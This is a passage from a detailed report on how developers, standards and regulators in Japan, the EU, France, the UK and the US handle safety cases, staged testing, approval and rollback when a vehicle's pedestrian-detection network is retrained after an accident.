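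**Monitoring.** A detector can't report the people it misses, and a monitor usually detects a weakness only after someone has been in danger. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check a network's outputs without knowing the correct ones, but they suggest several indirect checks. Pedestrians can't vanish between two video frames, so a track that suddenly disappears suggests an error. A moisture sensor can warn of fog in which the network is known to perform poorly. Readings from different sensors can also be checked against each other.

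Suppose the camera normally confirms 98% of the pedestrian-sized objects that the lidar finds in the path, so it fails to confirm about ten in every 500. If it fails to confirm 20 in 500 after retraining, this is strong evidence that the rate has changed, because 20 or more failures would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the rate were still 2%.

Another of their monitors counts how often the network detects a certain class of object. In their example, the network is right 87% of the time and encounters such an object once every ten hours, which implies an error about every 77 hours. If encounters become twice as common, so do errors, and the safety case needs revision. However, this monitor relies on the network's own detections. If parked bicycles became twice as common and the retrained network missed half of them, the count would hardly change.

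Monitoring can therefore shorten the time an unsafe model stays in service, which helps if the other premises turn out to be wrong, but it can't justify releasing a model whose safety is otherwise in doubt.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages. Each has a template for one part of the argument, which developers fill in as they work:

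| Stage | What the developer does | For the cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Works out how the component could contribute to harm | A missed bicycle leads to a collision if no other sensor triggers the brakes |
| 2. Requirements | Turns safety requirements into measurable ones | The network detects parked bicycles at ten metres or more |
| 3. Data | Shows that the training and test data suit the requirements | The images include bicycles from all sides, with correct labels |
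| 4. Learning | Justifies the type of network, the training and the choice of version | The chosen version has an acceptable balance of misses and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Tests the network on data not used in development | Independent testers use new bicycles |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the network in the real vehicle | The network still meets its requirements on the cart's computer |

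In the verification stage, testers include many difficult but realistic cases, and they can sometimes add a mathematical proof. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector and a model of fog. The proof shows that fog up to a certain density cannot change how the detector classifies any sign in the test set. It doesn't cover other signs, and such methods are still too slow for many of the large networks used in industry.

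At the deployment stage, the developer has to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own hardware. The vehicle's computer often runs a compressed version of the network with rounded parameters. These changes can push a pedestrian's score just below the threshold. Paterson and colleagues apply this stage to every later update as well as to the first installation.

People have used AMLAS for a system that recommends sepsis treatment, a satellite-based wildfire alert and SMIRK, the simulated braking system. The most relevant example of a safety case changing after deployment is a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its users encountered a hazard the designers had not identified, in which the software could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The team then had to return to the hazard analysis from the first stage. A shuttle could have a similar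 problem if its network recognised a bicycle but drew a box that left out the pedal.

These applications show that teams can follow the method and that it can reveal gaps. There seems to be no study of whether it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to set precise requirements for a network and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### Which stages to repeat after a change

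Picardi and colleagues say that under current practice, a retrained model must go through the whole AMLAS process again. They propose a shorter procedure called transfer assurance. While building the first safety case, the developer identifies the assumptions that could become false and creates monitors for them. A change analysis starts when a monitor gives a warning or the developer wants to improve the model. People who understand the safety case decide which claims the change affects and explain their reasoning in a change impact report. If retraining is necessary, they plan the retraining and the new safety work together, then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

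Picardi and colleagues don't provide a list of stages to repeat for each kind of change. For a network retrained with more parked bicycles, a reasonable division would be:

| Stage | What to repeat | What to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Anything the accident contradicted | The rest of the hazard analysis |
| Requirements | Those for parked bicycles and similar objects | Requirements for other objects, unless they share the weakness |
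| Data | Checks of the new images and labels | Checks of the old images, unless bad labels contributed |
| Learning | Everything about the new training run | Little beyond the reasons for choosing this type of network |
| Verification | All tests, old and new | The test recordings, but not the old results |
| Deployment | Tests in the vehicle | Checks of hardware that hasn't changed |

Picardi and colleagues hope to save more work by freezing large parts of the network and retraining the rest. But the retrained parts can combine the frozen features in new ways, so the network's score for any pedestrian may change, and every verification test is still necessary.

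A practical compromise is to keep the test data and discard the old test results, as long as the developers haven't used those recordings for training. Preparing the data is often the most work. Recording and labelling 10,000 encounters may have taken months, whereas running them through a new model takes only computer time.

Changes that leave the network the same call for different checks. If the developer lowers the threshold, they can recalculate the test results from stored scores. If they restrict the service to daylight, the safety case needs evidence that somebody stops the shuttle before dusk. If someone mounts a lidar 20 centimetres higher, the old recordings may no longer represent what the sensor measures.

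Engineers still have to use judgment to decide what to repeat. Picardi and colleagues say there is no guidance yet on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system instead, and that they don't yet have a strategy for partially re-assuring a model trained in increments. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) says AMLAS also lacks software support for updating a safety case, and proposes a tool to provide it. Such a tool could flag every claim that relies on an outdated test, but engineers would still have to decide whether a new miss matters.

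### What the technical standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that continues throughout a product's life, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Developers use safety performance indicators to check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold in service (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). For the cart, one indicator could be the share of lidar objects that the camera fails to confirm. An accident involving a bicycle would be direct evidence against one of the safety case's claims.

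UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, so it doesn't determine whether the repaired cart is safe enough. Its third edition added requirements for the period after an incident, but those UL Standards & Engagement highlights concern emergency responders and other people at the scene, not retraining.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and addresses changes more directly. Abbaspour and colleagues report that it requires developers to monitor AI systems in operation, have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and re-approve any modified system before releasing it again. It also requires links in both directions between safety requirements and the data that support them. After the accident, a developer could therefore start from the requirement for parked bicycles and find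 the relevant images, or start from a set of faulty labels and find every requirement that relied on them. Re-approval under ISO/PAS 8800 is separate from an authority's permission to drive.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems as a whole. Chen and colleagues base four steps on it: monitoring, incident handling, change management and field updates. Incident handling includes finding the causes and choosing corrective and preventive actions. Change management then includes assessing the impact of the change, repeating verification and validation, recording the new configuration, updating the safety case and informing those affected.

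The three documents largely agree on the process, but a developer can follow every step and still test the system on too few bicycles. The assessor therefore has to examine the evidence as well as check that each step took place.

### Proposals and demonstrated use

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, propose a life cycle for the safety argument in which developers start from a general template, adapt it to their vehicle during design, and maintain the argument after release. The researchers warn against collecting evidence first and building an argument around it, because developers then tend to argue for whatever the available evidence supports.

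When an indicator exceeds its limit or an incident occurs, the life cycle allows three kinds of update. For the cart, the developers could adjust a limit they had guessed, add a claim about objects that stick into the path, or add that claim to the template for all future vehicles. Adjusting a limit makes sense if better data show the limit was wrong. But it is also the easiest way to make a warning disappear, so any adjustment after an accident should need an independent assessor's approval.

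Loba and colleagues demonstrate the life cycle with one small example, an automated truck that must recognise heavy snowfall and stop safely. The example includes suitable indicators, such as how often the truck fails to detect snowfall, but no field data or actual repair.

Chen and colleagues applied their Assurance 2.0 framework to a real driving system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. The framework divides a vehicle's life into 15 steps and produces at least 150 smaller safety cases. The paper gives three samples, on requirements and data, the qualifications of test staff, and procedures after release. The evidence for incident handling is a set of documented techniques and an audit of them. This can show that the company has a sensible procedure, but not that the procedure led to a safe repair. They left the software for generating the diagrams to future work.

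Neither publication follows a vehicle from an accident through retraining to a revised safety case. A small shuttle company could reasonably adopt the defeaters and indicators immediately, because they require little more than a spreadsheet, but maintaining 150 smaller cases for four carts is harder to justify.

### Relying on an independent safety layer

A developer can add a simpler system that stops the shuttle when the retrained network fails, instead of proving that the network detects every bicycle. One version monitors a corridor slightly wider than the shuttle and as long as its stopping distance. If lidar or ultrasonic sensors detect something in the corridor, a short program cuts the motor and applies the brakes, whatever the network's output. The added system can brake the shuttle but must never be able to cancel braking. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which could cancel braking, rejected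 real pedestrians.

Thomas and Conrad (2025) conclude in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that for most safety-critical uses, a learned component needs support from other parts of the system, such as conventional detectors, a different network or a comparison with maps. They contrast neural networks with ordinary software, where engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement and check that the tests have run all of it. A single random image can run most of the code in a neural network, so this check gives almost no information about what the network has learned.

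They also report that the railway research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. If a shuttle had the same target, a network and a safety layer that each missed 10% of obstacles would seem to meet it, since 10% × 10% = 1%. But this is correct only if their failures are independent. Suppose both have trouble with the same 20% of encounters, perhaps because the objects are thin, dark or wet:

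| | Share of encounters | Network misses | Layer misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult | 20% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Easy | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Together the network and the layer miss 5%, five times the target, even though their failures are independent within the difficult group. Using separate computers and programmers doesn't solve this problem. The developer has to collect encounters that the network missed and measure how often the layer stops the shuttle in them.

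Shared equipment can also make both systems fail at once, for example through a power failure, a wrong clock or mud on the front of the vehicle. Relying on the same planned path can be just as dangerous. In Hachioji, a safety layer that checked only the planned path would also have missed the tree, so the layer should calculate its corridor from the actual angle of the wheels.

Simple sensors have considerable blind spots. Lidar software may delete a low object when it filters out the road surface, or a thin one when it filters out rain. Ultrasonic sensors can miss small surfaces, and their nominal range can be misleading. The Eiheiji cart hit the test dummy at 5 km/h, a speed from which it should have stopped within about 1.2 metres, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 2 m/s². Its ultrasonic brake must have reacted at much less than its nominal range of five metres, or braked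 less effectively than assumed.

A simple layer also can't judge whether someone is about to step into the road. At 20 km/h, a shuttle needs about 10.5 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.9 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s covers 2.3 metres. To protect everyone who might step out, the layer would have to brake for anyone within 2.3 metres of the shuttle's path, which on many streets means most people on the pavement. The athlete in the Paralympic village approached the bus from the side, so checking only a corridor directly in front of it would not have helped.

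Making the layer more sensitive causes more sudden stops, which carry the dangers already seen in Columbus and Gothenburg. Thomas and Conrad therefore list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal for trains.

Suppose a network would cause one collision per 100,000 km, and a safety layer prevents 90% of these collisions but brakes hard unnecessarily once every 200 km. Over 100,000 km, the layer prevents 0.9 collisions on average and makes 500 unnecessary stops. If one in 1,000 of those stops injures a passenger, the layer causes 0.5 injuries. If one in 500 does, it causes one injury, and whether it improves safety depends on how serious the injuries and collisions are.

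Gentler braking reduces this risk but needs more distance. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², which most of the standing volunteers in Krašna's experiment could probably tolerate, the cart needs 7.2 metres to stop from 12 km/h, which is beyond the ultrasonic sensors' range. From 8 km/h it needs only about 3.6 metres, so reducing the speed may help the layer more than improving its software.

The best argument for relying on the layer is that it doesn't change when the developer retrains the network. Its code and braking tests remain valid, and evidence about it can accumulate over many versions of the network. It can also stop for objects that no one thought to include in the training data, and it protects against some faults unrelated to recognition. But if the new network misses different objects, the layer has to catch different objects, so the developer must measure again how often it catches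 them.

Those who would rather prove the model itself safe can reply that braking at the last moment is a poor substitute for good perception. A network that recognises a child on the pavement can make the shuttle slow down early and gently, before anything enters the corridor. To do the same, the layer would have to classify people and predict their movements, which would bring back the problems it was meant to avoid. A developer may also become less careful about the network because the layer seems to make its errors harmless.

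How much the safety case can rely on the layer depends mainly on speed and traffic. For a cart on a separate path at 8 km/h, the safety case can rely mostly on the layer to handle objects already in the way, provided that tests show it works for pedals and other thin objects. The requirement for the network can then be less demanding. At 20 km/h beside a busy pavement, the shuttle has to predict what people will do, so the developer needs strong evidence for the network even if the layer works perfectly.

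## Approval of the change and return to service

Suppose the cart's developers have retrained its network on parked bicycles, tested it and updated the safety case. Whether they may simply install it depends on the country and on the kind of permission under which the service runs:

| Permission | Does retraining need fresh approval? | Who decides | What they examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type approval of the vehicle or its driving system | Yes, if it affects the performance that the authority approved | A vehicle approval authority | The maker's safety documents and test results, plus some tests of the authority's own |
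| Permit for a route or service | Usually only if the route, speed, staffing or other operating conditions change | A transport, police or local authority | The operating plan, staff training and accident procedures |
| Certificate for the maker's software-update process | No, but the maker must check whether each update affects the type approval | A vehicle approval authority | The maker's procedures and update records |
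| The maker's own certification, followed by a recall if there is a defect | No | The maker, though a regulator can investigate afterwards | The maker relies on its own tests, and the regulator receives a report on the defect |

A shuttle service may need several kinds of authorisation at once. Perren and colleagues describe type approval as a judgement about the vehicle and an operating licence as a judgement about the organisation. They propose that the maker and the operator both assess every change. Some changes would then need new approval, while others would be acceptable without it because the authority has already audited the company's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks).

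Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies, an authority audits the vehicle maker's software-update process and issues a certificate that lasts three years. The maker itself must first determine and record whether each update, such as a retrained model, affects anything in the type approval. If it does, the maker must apply for an extension or a new approval, and the software gets a new identification number.

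The safest assumption is that every retrained detector affects the approval, since new parameters can change how the shuttle responds to any pedestrian. The main objection is that full approval can take months, during which the old model may stay on the road. Agreeing on the tests in advance would help. If the sensors and the ODD are unchanged and the new model has no important new misses in the assessor's hidden tests, the authority might only need to check the results. Otherwise the maker would go through the full process.

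### Japan

A driverless service in Japan needs approval for both the vehicle and its operation. AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ (2024), a government working group on rules for automated vehicles, describes the sequence. The transport ministry first approves the driving system and sets the conditions under which it may drive. The operator then submits a plan, including the route and the response to accidents, to the prefecture's public safety commission. A service with paying passengers also needs permission to operate as a transport business.

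Retraining alone is mainly a matter for the ministry. Since 2020, makers have needed the minister's permission for software modifications that could make a vehicle fall short of the safety standards. The ministry checks the modified vehicle and the applicant's ability to manage updates. A retrained pedestrian detector would probably need this permission. A change to the route or the accident procedures would go to the commission instead.

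After an accident, the authorities can provisionally suspend the operating permit if traffic safety requires it. They can also order the operator to take certain measures, and revoke the permit if the operator disobeys. Makers and operators must allow inspections and provide reports.

Investigators have much weaker powers. In May 2025, a working group of Japan's transport ministry noted that the committee investigating automated-vehicle accidents relies on voluntary cooperation and had been unable to question everyone involved in a case. It recommended an independent body with legal powers, such as the Japan Transport Safety Board. This body would investigate accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, accidents that could easily have done so, such as rollovers or fires, and serious traffic violations, such as running a red light.

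The minor collision at Eiheiji would probably not qualify. Under the same proposal, the ministry would collect and analyse data on minor accidents and near misses and publish the results. This data could be more useful for learned perception than the formal investigations, because a detector's weaknesses usually appear first in minor events.

### The European Union and the UN rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a national authority approves an automated driving system, including one for shuttles on fixed routes or in predefined areas. Each member state still regulates local transport services and the operation of these vehicles on its roads, so approval does not automatically allow a shuttle to run in a particular town.

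The maker has to show that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines this as an overall risk no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A shuttle could meet this limit even if its perception model missed most pedestrians in fog at dusk. However, the regulation also requires the system to respond appropriately to relevant objects, such as wheelchair users and bicycles, throughout its operational design domain. An assessor can therefore ask for separate results for each operating condition.

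Under the EU's general type-approval law, the maker must tell the authority when the approved documents change. The authority then decides whether to amend the approval, extend it after more tests or require a new one. When a maker seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, the 2022 regulation calls for avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Reusing earlier results makes sense for tests of the brakes alone, but old detection tests provide little evidence of how a retrained network will perform.

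Retraining can also affect whether the shuttle stays within its acceleration limit. If passengers are allowed to stand, the shuttle's combined forward and sideways acceleration should normally stay within 2.4 m/s², although it may exceed this in an emergency. Krašna's volunteers could not stand still at 2.5 m/s², so even braking within the limit may force some passengers to take a step. A retrained detector that detects pedestrians later, or reports harmless objects more often, could make the shuttle exceed the limit more often.

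The regulation's recording rules are of limited use for investigating perception. The system must log 17 kinds of events, including emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, together with the software version, which shows whether the old or the new model was in use. But the list does not include missed pedestrians, and timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is too coarse to show when the shuttle detected someone.

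After an accident, the system must not resume normal operation until its own checks or an on-board or remote operator confirms that it is in a safe state. This step can catch a broken camera, but a network that can't recognise parked bicycles will pass the self-check just as it did before the accident.

The EU originally limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* begins to lift this limit, but only for automated parking. The limit still applies to shuttles, though it has little effect on a service with four vehicles.

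UN Regulation 185 on automated driving was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the formal notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, rather than about a month after the June vote, as UN News had expected. A parallel global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley explains.

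Regulation 185 relies more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations. This suits learned perception, since no fixed set of tests can cover a whole ODD. The result also depends heavily, though, on whether the authority's staff can find the weak points in a safety case.

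The rules for returning to service are still incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) has a list of working papers from October that includes a European Commission proposal for recovery plans after fleet-wide failures. The Commission also wants in-service findings to lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. Britain's own list of gaps includes the lack of provisions for reactivating a system after a fault has cleared.

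### France and the United Kingdom

France approves the vehicle, the route and the way the service runs as a single "automated road transport system". The developers must show that this system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one. An approved independent body evaluates their demonstration, and the organiser of the service, often a local transport authority, then decides whether to open it. The independent body audits the service after it opens. Douchain and Arbaretier list the official guide to this body's work.

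Under the French rules, a substantial modification needs a new safety demonstration and a new opinion from the independent body. A modification is substantial if it changes the safety assessment. Retraining a pedestrian detector would usually qualify, because the assessment depends on what the shuttle detects. The French system suits shuttles well because the assessor can consider the retrained detector together with local hazards, such as a hedge that hides a crossing. But a developer with the same shuttle in 20 towns may need 20 local assessments.

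The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also separates these decisions. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A vehicle without a driver also needs a licensed operator, and passenger services can get special permits. Local bodies must consent to some of these permits, such as those for services that resemble taxis. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

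Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. It can demand information, and a company that withholds or falsifies safety information may be committing a crime. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what happened without assigning blame. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations and doesn't list the software changes that need fresh authorisation. In 2025, the government planned to start issuing permits for automated passenger services in spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

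Perren and colleagues wrote their proposals for low-speed vehicles before the Act, but they describe the period after an accident more concretely. The regulator would assess how serious and urgent the problem is and could issue a legally binding notice that limits operation, for example by forbidding the shuttle to run after dusk. The maker would then repair the system and update the safety case, and the regulator would lift the notice after approving the changes. When the weakness appears only in known conditions, limiting operation is better than having to choose between full service and none.

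### The United States and Cruise's recall

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves an ordinary vehicle in advance. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it doesn't normally approve the repair before the maker carries it out. In 2021 it also began requiring companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles.

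The federal standards were written for vehicles with steering wheels and other equipment that many shuttles lack, so these shuttles need NHTSA's permission to run. This gives the agency more control over them than over ordinary cars, and it used that control when it paused EasyMile's shuttles. States can also require permits. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking public comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and improvements after deployment.

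A case involving the robotaxi company Cruise shows how a maker updates a whole fleet after an accident, which no documented shuttle case does. In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Nobody was hurt. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had detected both sections of the bus before the rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the rear section's movement from the expected path of the hidden front section, so the car braked too late when the bus stopped.

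Within two days, engineers had changed the software, tested it and installed it in the whole fleet. Cruise formally recalled the earlier versions after this repair. The company doesn't say whether the predictor was a learned component or whether the repair involved retraining.

Cruise based its claim that the problem was rare on data and simulations. Its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. That record is useful, but it can't show that the repair worked. If the old rate was one such collision per million miles, the fleet would have needed to drive about three million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. It could not drive nearly that far in two days, so confidence in the repair had to depend on the simulations and the explanation of the error.

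The fast update helped if the repair was good, because every car with the old software could have made the same mistake. But a fleet-wide update spreads any new error to every vehicle at once. A shuttle company could install the new model in one town first. If the old model is too dangerous to keep running elsewhere, the company can suspend service in the other towns until the first shuttle has driven with the new model for a while.

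### Three returns to service in Japan

Three accidents with automated vehicles in Japan show how differently operators handle a restart:

| | Tokoname, 2024 | Nakatsugawa, 2024 | Komatsu, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time without automated service | 18 days | 13 days for public rides | 83 days |
| Cause in the restart notice | System settings for the route | None given | Steering equipment used only in automated mode |
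| Work before the restart | Investigation, countermeasures and consultation with authorities | Investigation, countermeasures and six days of set-up runs | Log analysis, inspections, re-enactments, new steering parts and test drives |
| First rides | One day, only for people connected with the project | Public rides | Manual service for six days, then automated service |
| Test results in the notice | None | None | The re-enactments did not reproduce the fault; no figures for the test drives |

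Aisan Technology, which ran the trial in Tokoname, had planned three days of demonstration rides for late January. After the accident it offered a single day, 7 February, and only to people connected with the project. The restriction was sensible because the company had resumed driving only two days earlier. The explanation in its notice refers to "settings" without specifying them. These could include the planned path, the speed or a detection threshold. Nothing suggests that a learned component was at fault, but the notice doesn't rule it out.

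In Nakatsugawa, where Aisan Technology also ran the trial, an accident damaged property on 10 October 2024. The company announced its findings a week later and began set-up runs on public roads the same day. It reported that these runs had solved the problem, and public rides resumed on 23 October. Driving without public passengers was a useful intermediate step, but the restart notice gives neither the distance driven nor the number of times the vehicle passed the accident site, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence was.

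The day after Komatsu's automated bus scraped a kerb in May 2026, the city reported that the logs showed a slow steering response. It suspended automated driving until it had found the cause and confirmed that the bus was safe. The city, the operator BOLDLY and the software company Tier IV investigated together. Komatsu's final notice gives the findings, the dates of the re-enactments and the repairs.

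Besides steering-angle monitoring, the operator added a function meant to keep the bus on its set line, or stop it, if the steering deviates. These safeguards make the restart easier to defend, although the notice doesn't give the limits at which they intervene.

Komatsu could also take its time because a replacement vehicle kept the bus service running. The other two were trials with booked rides, and a short trial gives its organisers a reason to restart before it ends. There is no evidence that this affected either decision, but an authority could reduce the pressure to restart by requiring a replacement service in the original contract.

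The six days of manual service in Komatsu could reveal problems with the brakes or the ordinary steering, but not with the equipment that had failed, because the bus uses that equipment only in automated mode. The test drives before the restart had to provide evidence about that equipment.

In Tokoname and Komatsu, a driver was on board and legally responsible, so neither service depended on the permit for driverless operation. None of the three notices mentions retraining. Eiheiji is still the closest precedent for repairing learned recognition, but the tests there have not been published.

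### A staged return

A developer can give a retrained model more responsibility in steps. For a shuttle that normally drives at 20 km/h, a reasonable sequence would be:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new model runs in the background while a person drives | New misses, false detections, an overloaded computer | The model misses a person in the path whom the driver or another detector noticed |
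| The shuttle drives itself without passengers | Late or hard braking, and how other traffic reacts | A collision, or staff having to prevent one |
| Passengers ride with an attendant | Falls, and trouble with boarding or with the attendant's role | A fall caused by braking, or the attendant having to brake for an object the shuttle missed |
| The attendant leaves and the top speed drops to 8 km/h | Whether remote staff notice problems and respond in time | A lost connection without a safe stop, or detection too late for 20 km/h |
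| Full service | Rare conditions and seasonal changes | Any important miss, or more hard braking than the agreed limit |

While a person drives the shuttle and the new model runs in the background, engineers can compare what the old and new models detect and how often each would make the shuttle brake hard. Suppose the old model has averaged two unnecessary hard stops per 500 km, and the new one would have made eight in the first 500 km. If the new model's true rate were also two per 500 km, eight or more stops would occur only about 0.1% of the time, so the developer should find the cause before going further. Because a person is driving, this stage can't show how following traffic would react to those stops.

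**Driving without passengers.** The shuttle now has to act on what it detects. The developer can place real bicycles beside the path and use dummies for pedestrians. Sandbags can simulate a full passenger load, which may lengthen the braking distance. This stage should include driving at the normal top speed of 20 km/h, so that the new model doesn't first reach it with passengers on board. An acceleration above 2.4 m/s² in ordinary driving would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

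Onboard attendants are weaker protection than they may seem, because they have to intervene before it is clear that the software has failed. At 20 km/h, the shuttle ordinarily needs 10.5 metres to stop. If the attendant waits until the shuttle is that far from a pedestrian to see whether it brakes, and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, the shuttle travels 8.3 metres before it begins to slow and hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

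Starting this stage at a lower speed gives the attendant more time. At 8 km/h, an attendant with the same reaction time needs 4.6 metres to stop, and so has about 2.7 seconds to decide when a pedestrian is visible at 10.5 metres. When the attendant intervenes, engineers can't see what the shuttle would have done by itself. They should replay each intervention and count it as a failure until they have shown that the shuttle would have stopped.

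Once the shuttle runs without an attendant, nobody on board can correct a mistake, so it is sensible to lower its speed again. At 8 km/h it needs 2.3 metres to stop. If it first detects a pedestrian at five metres, it would stop in time at this speed but not at 20 km/h. The developer should therefore check whether the model detected each pedestrian early enough for the shuttle to stop from its normal speed. Drivers may try to overtake a slow shuttle, so this stage isn't suitable for every street.

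**Full service** is the first chance to observe the new model in some rare conditions, so monitoring has to be closer than usual. If the developer retrained the model in May, its first dark evenings in service will come in autumn. The operator can keep an attendant on board or reduce the speed on those evenings.

The length of each stage should depend on the number and variety of encounters, not the number of days. Six days of clear weather with 50 pedestrians a day and no misses support, at best, a claim that the miss rate in clear weather is below about 1%.

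Measures such as time to collision can help staff decide which events to review. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested how well such measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to stop a service.

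The developer, the operator and the authority should agree before the first stage on which warnings will stop the service. The attendant or remote supervisor must also be able to stop the service without asking the developer. Otherwise the people with the strongest interest in continuing the service will decide whether a warning is serious enough to stop it.

### When rolling back is unsafe

If a model retrained after an accident performs badly, reinstalling the old one may restore the weakness that caused the accident. Reinstalling works well when the developer retrained for a minor improvement and the old model has a good record.

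Suppose the retrained network detects parked bicycles but makes the shuttle brake hard for shadows. The old network doesn't brake for shadows but misses 40% of parked bicycles. Neither version is ready for normal service. The operator could run the old one if staff keep bicycles off the path and the shuttle drives slowly enough for its independent safety layer to stop it in time. If those measures aren't reliable, the operator would have to use a human driver or suspend service.

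Rolling back to the old model can also be unsafe if other parts of the system have changed. A new camera may produce different colours, or engineers may have adjusted the detection threshold and the braking rules for the new model. Rolling back only the model would then create a combination that nobody has tested. The developer has to restore the complete earlier configuration, which may be impossible if the old camera is gone.

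UN Regulation 156 requires a vehicle to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails. This protects against an interrupted installation, but the previous model may still be unsafe to drive with. Going back to a version recalled in the United States, for example, would restore the defect. In Japan, the transport ministry's working group concluded that operators may have a duty to keep the software up to date, so an operator who keeps an old version could find it harder to avoid liability. This is not a reason to install an update before it is ready, because the operator can suspend the service instead.

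The developer should plan the fallback before installing the retrained model. For each condition that triggers the fallback, the plan should state whether the shuttle returns to the old version, runs under restrictions or stays in the depot. It should also name the person who decides.

### Independent review and the maker's knowledge

The maker knows the network, the training data and the rest of the software better than anyone else. An outside reviewer may need months to understand the system, and may focus on paperwork because it is easier to check than a neural network. Cruise repaired its fleet within two days, which no outside body could plausibly have done.

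But the maker also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding, and it often decides what information others see. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation.

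This case involves only one company, but it shows that a regulator can't rely on a maker's summary, even when the maker has complete recordings. The risk was also serious for the return to service, because officials who knew only about the first impact would have examined whether the car could have braked earlier, but not why it moved again with a person underneath.

Often one company makes the shuttle and another makes its software. In the October working papers, the British government considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could allow independent audits of the system and avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle. But the government warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility might be unclear. After an accident like the one in Gothenburg, both problems could delay the repair.

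Newer software may make independent review harder. Japan's paper for the same meeting raises concerns that when one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, it is hard to see how the model reaches its decisions, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The maker's engineers have these problems too, so their advantage over an outside reviewer may shrink. If it does, independent tests of behaviour become more valuable compared with the maker's explanations.

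An independent reviewer needs a copy of the raw recordings, the exact old and new versions of the network, and a way to run both on test data the developer has never seen. The reviewer can do this without understanding every parameter. The developer can keep the network on its own premises, as long as the reviewer chooses the tests and receives the complete results. The developer should also tell the reviewer how many versions it trained and which tests the rejected ones failed.

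Perren and colleagues propose that the regulator normally receive a shorter report on the safety case but be able to demand the full version. After an accident, it makes sense for the regulator to demand at least the parts on perception, because the accident casts doubt on an approval that was based on the shorter report.

Small authorities may not be able to afford this expertise. The Japanese working group suggests that an accident investigator could commission universities and research institutes and ask makers for access to special equipment. Several towns could also share an assessor. If the maker pays, the authority should at least choose the assessor, so that the assessor doesn't lose the next contract for writing a critical report.

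The maker could also publish much of the evidence without revealing the network's parameters or passengers' faces. A restart notice could state how many encounters the new model handled, how many people or objects it missed, in which conditions engineers tested it, and what would make the operator suspend service again.
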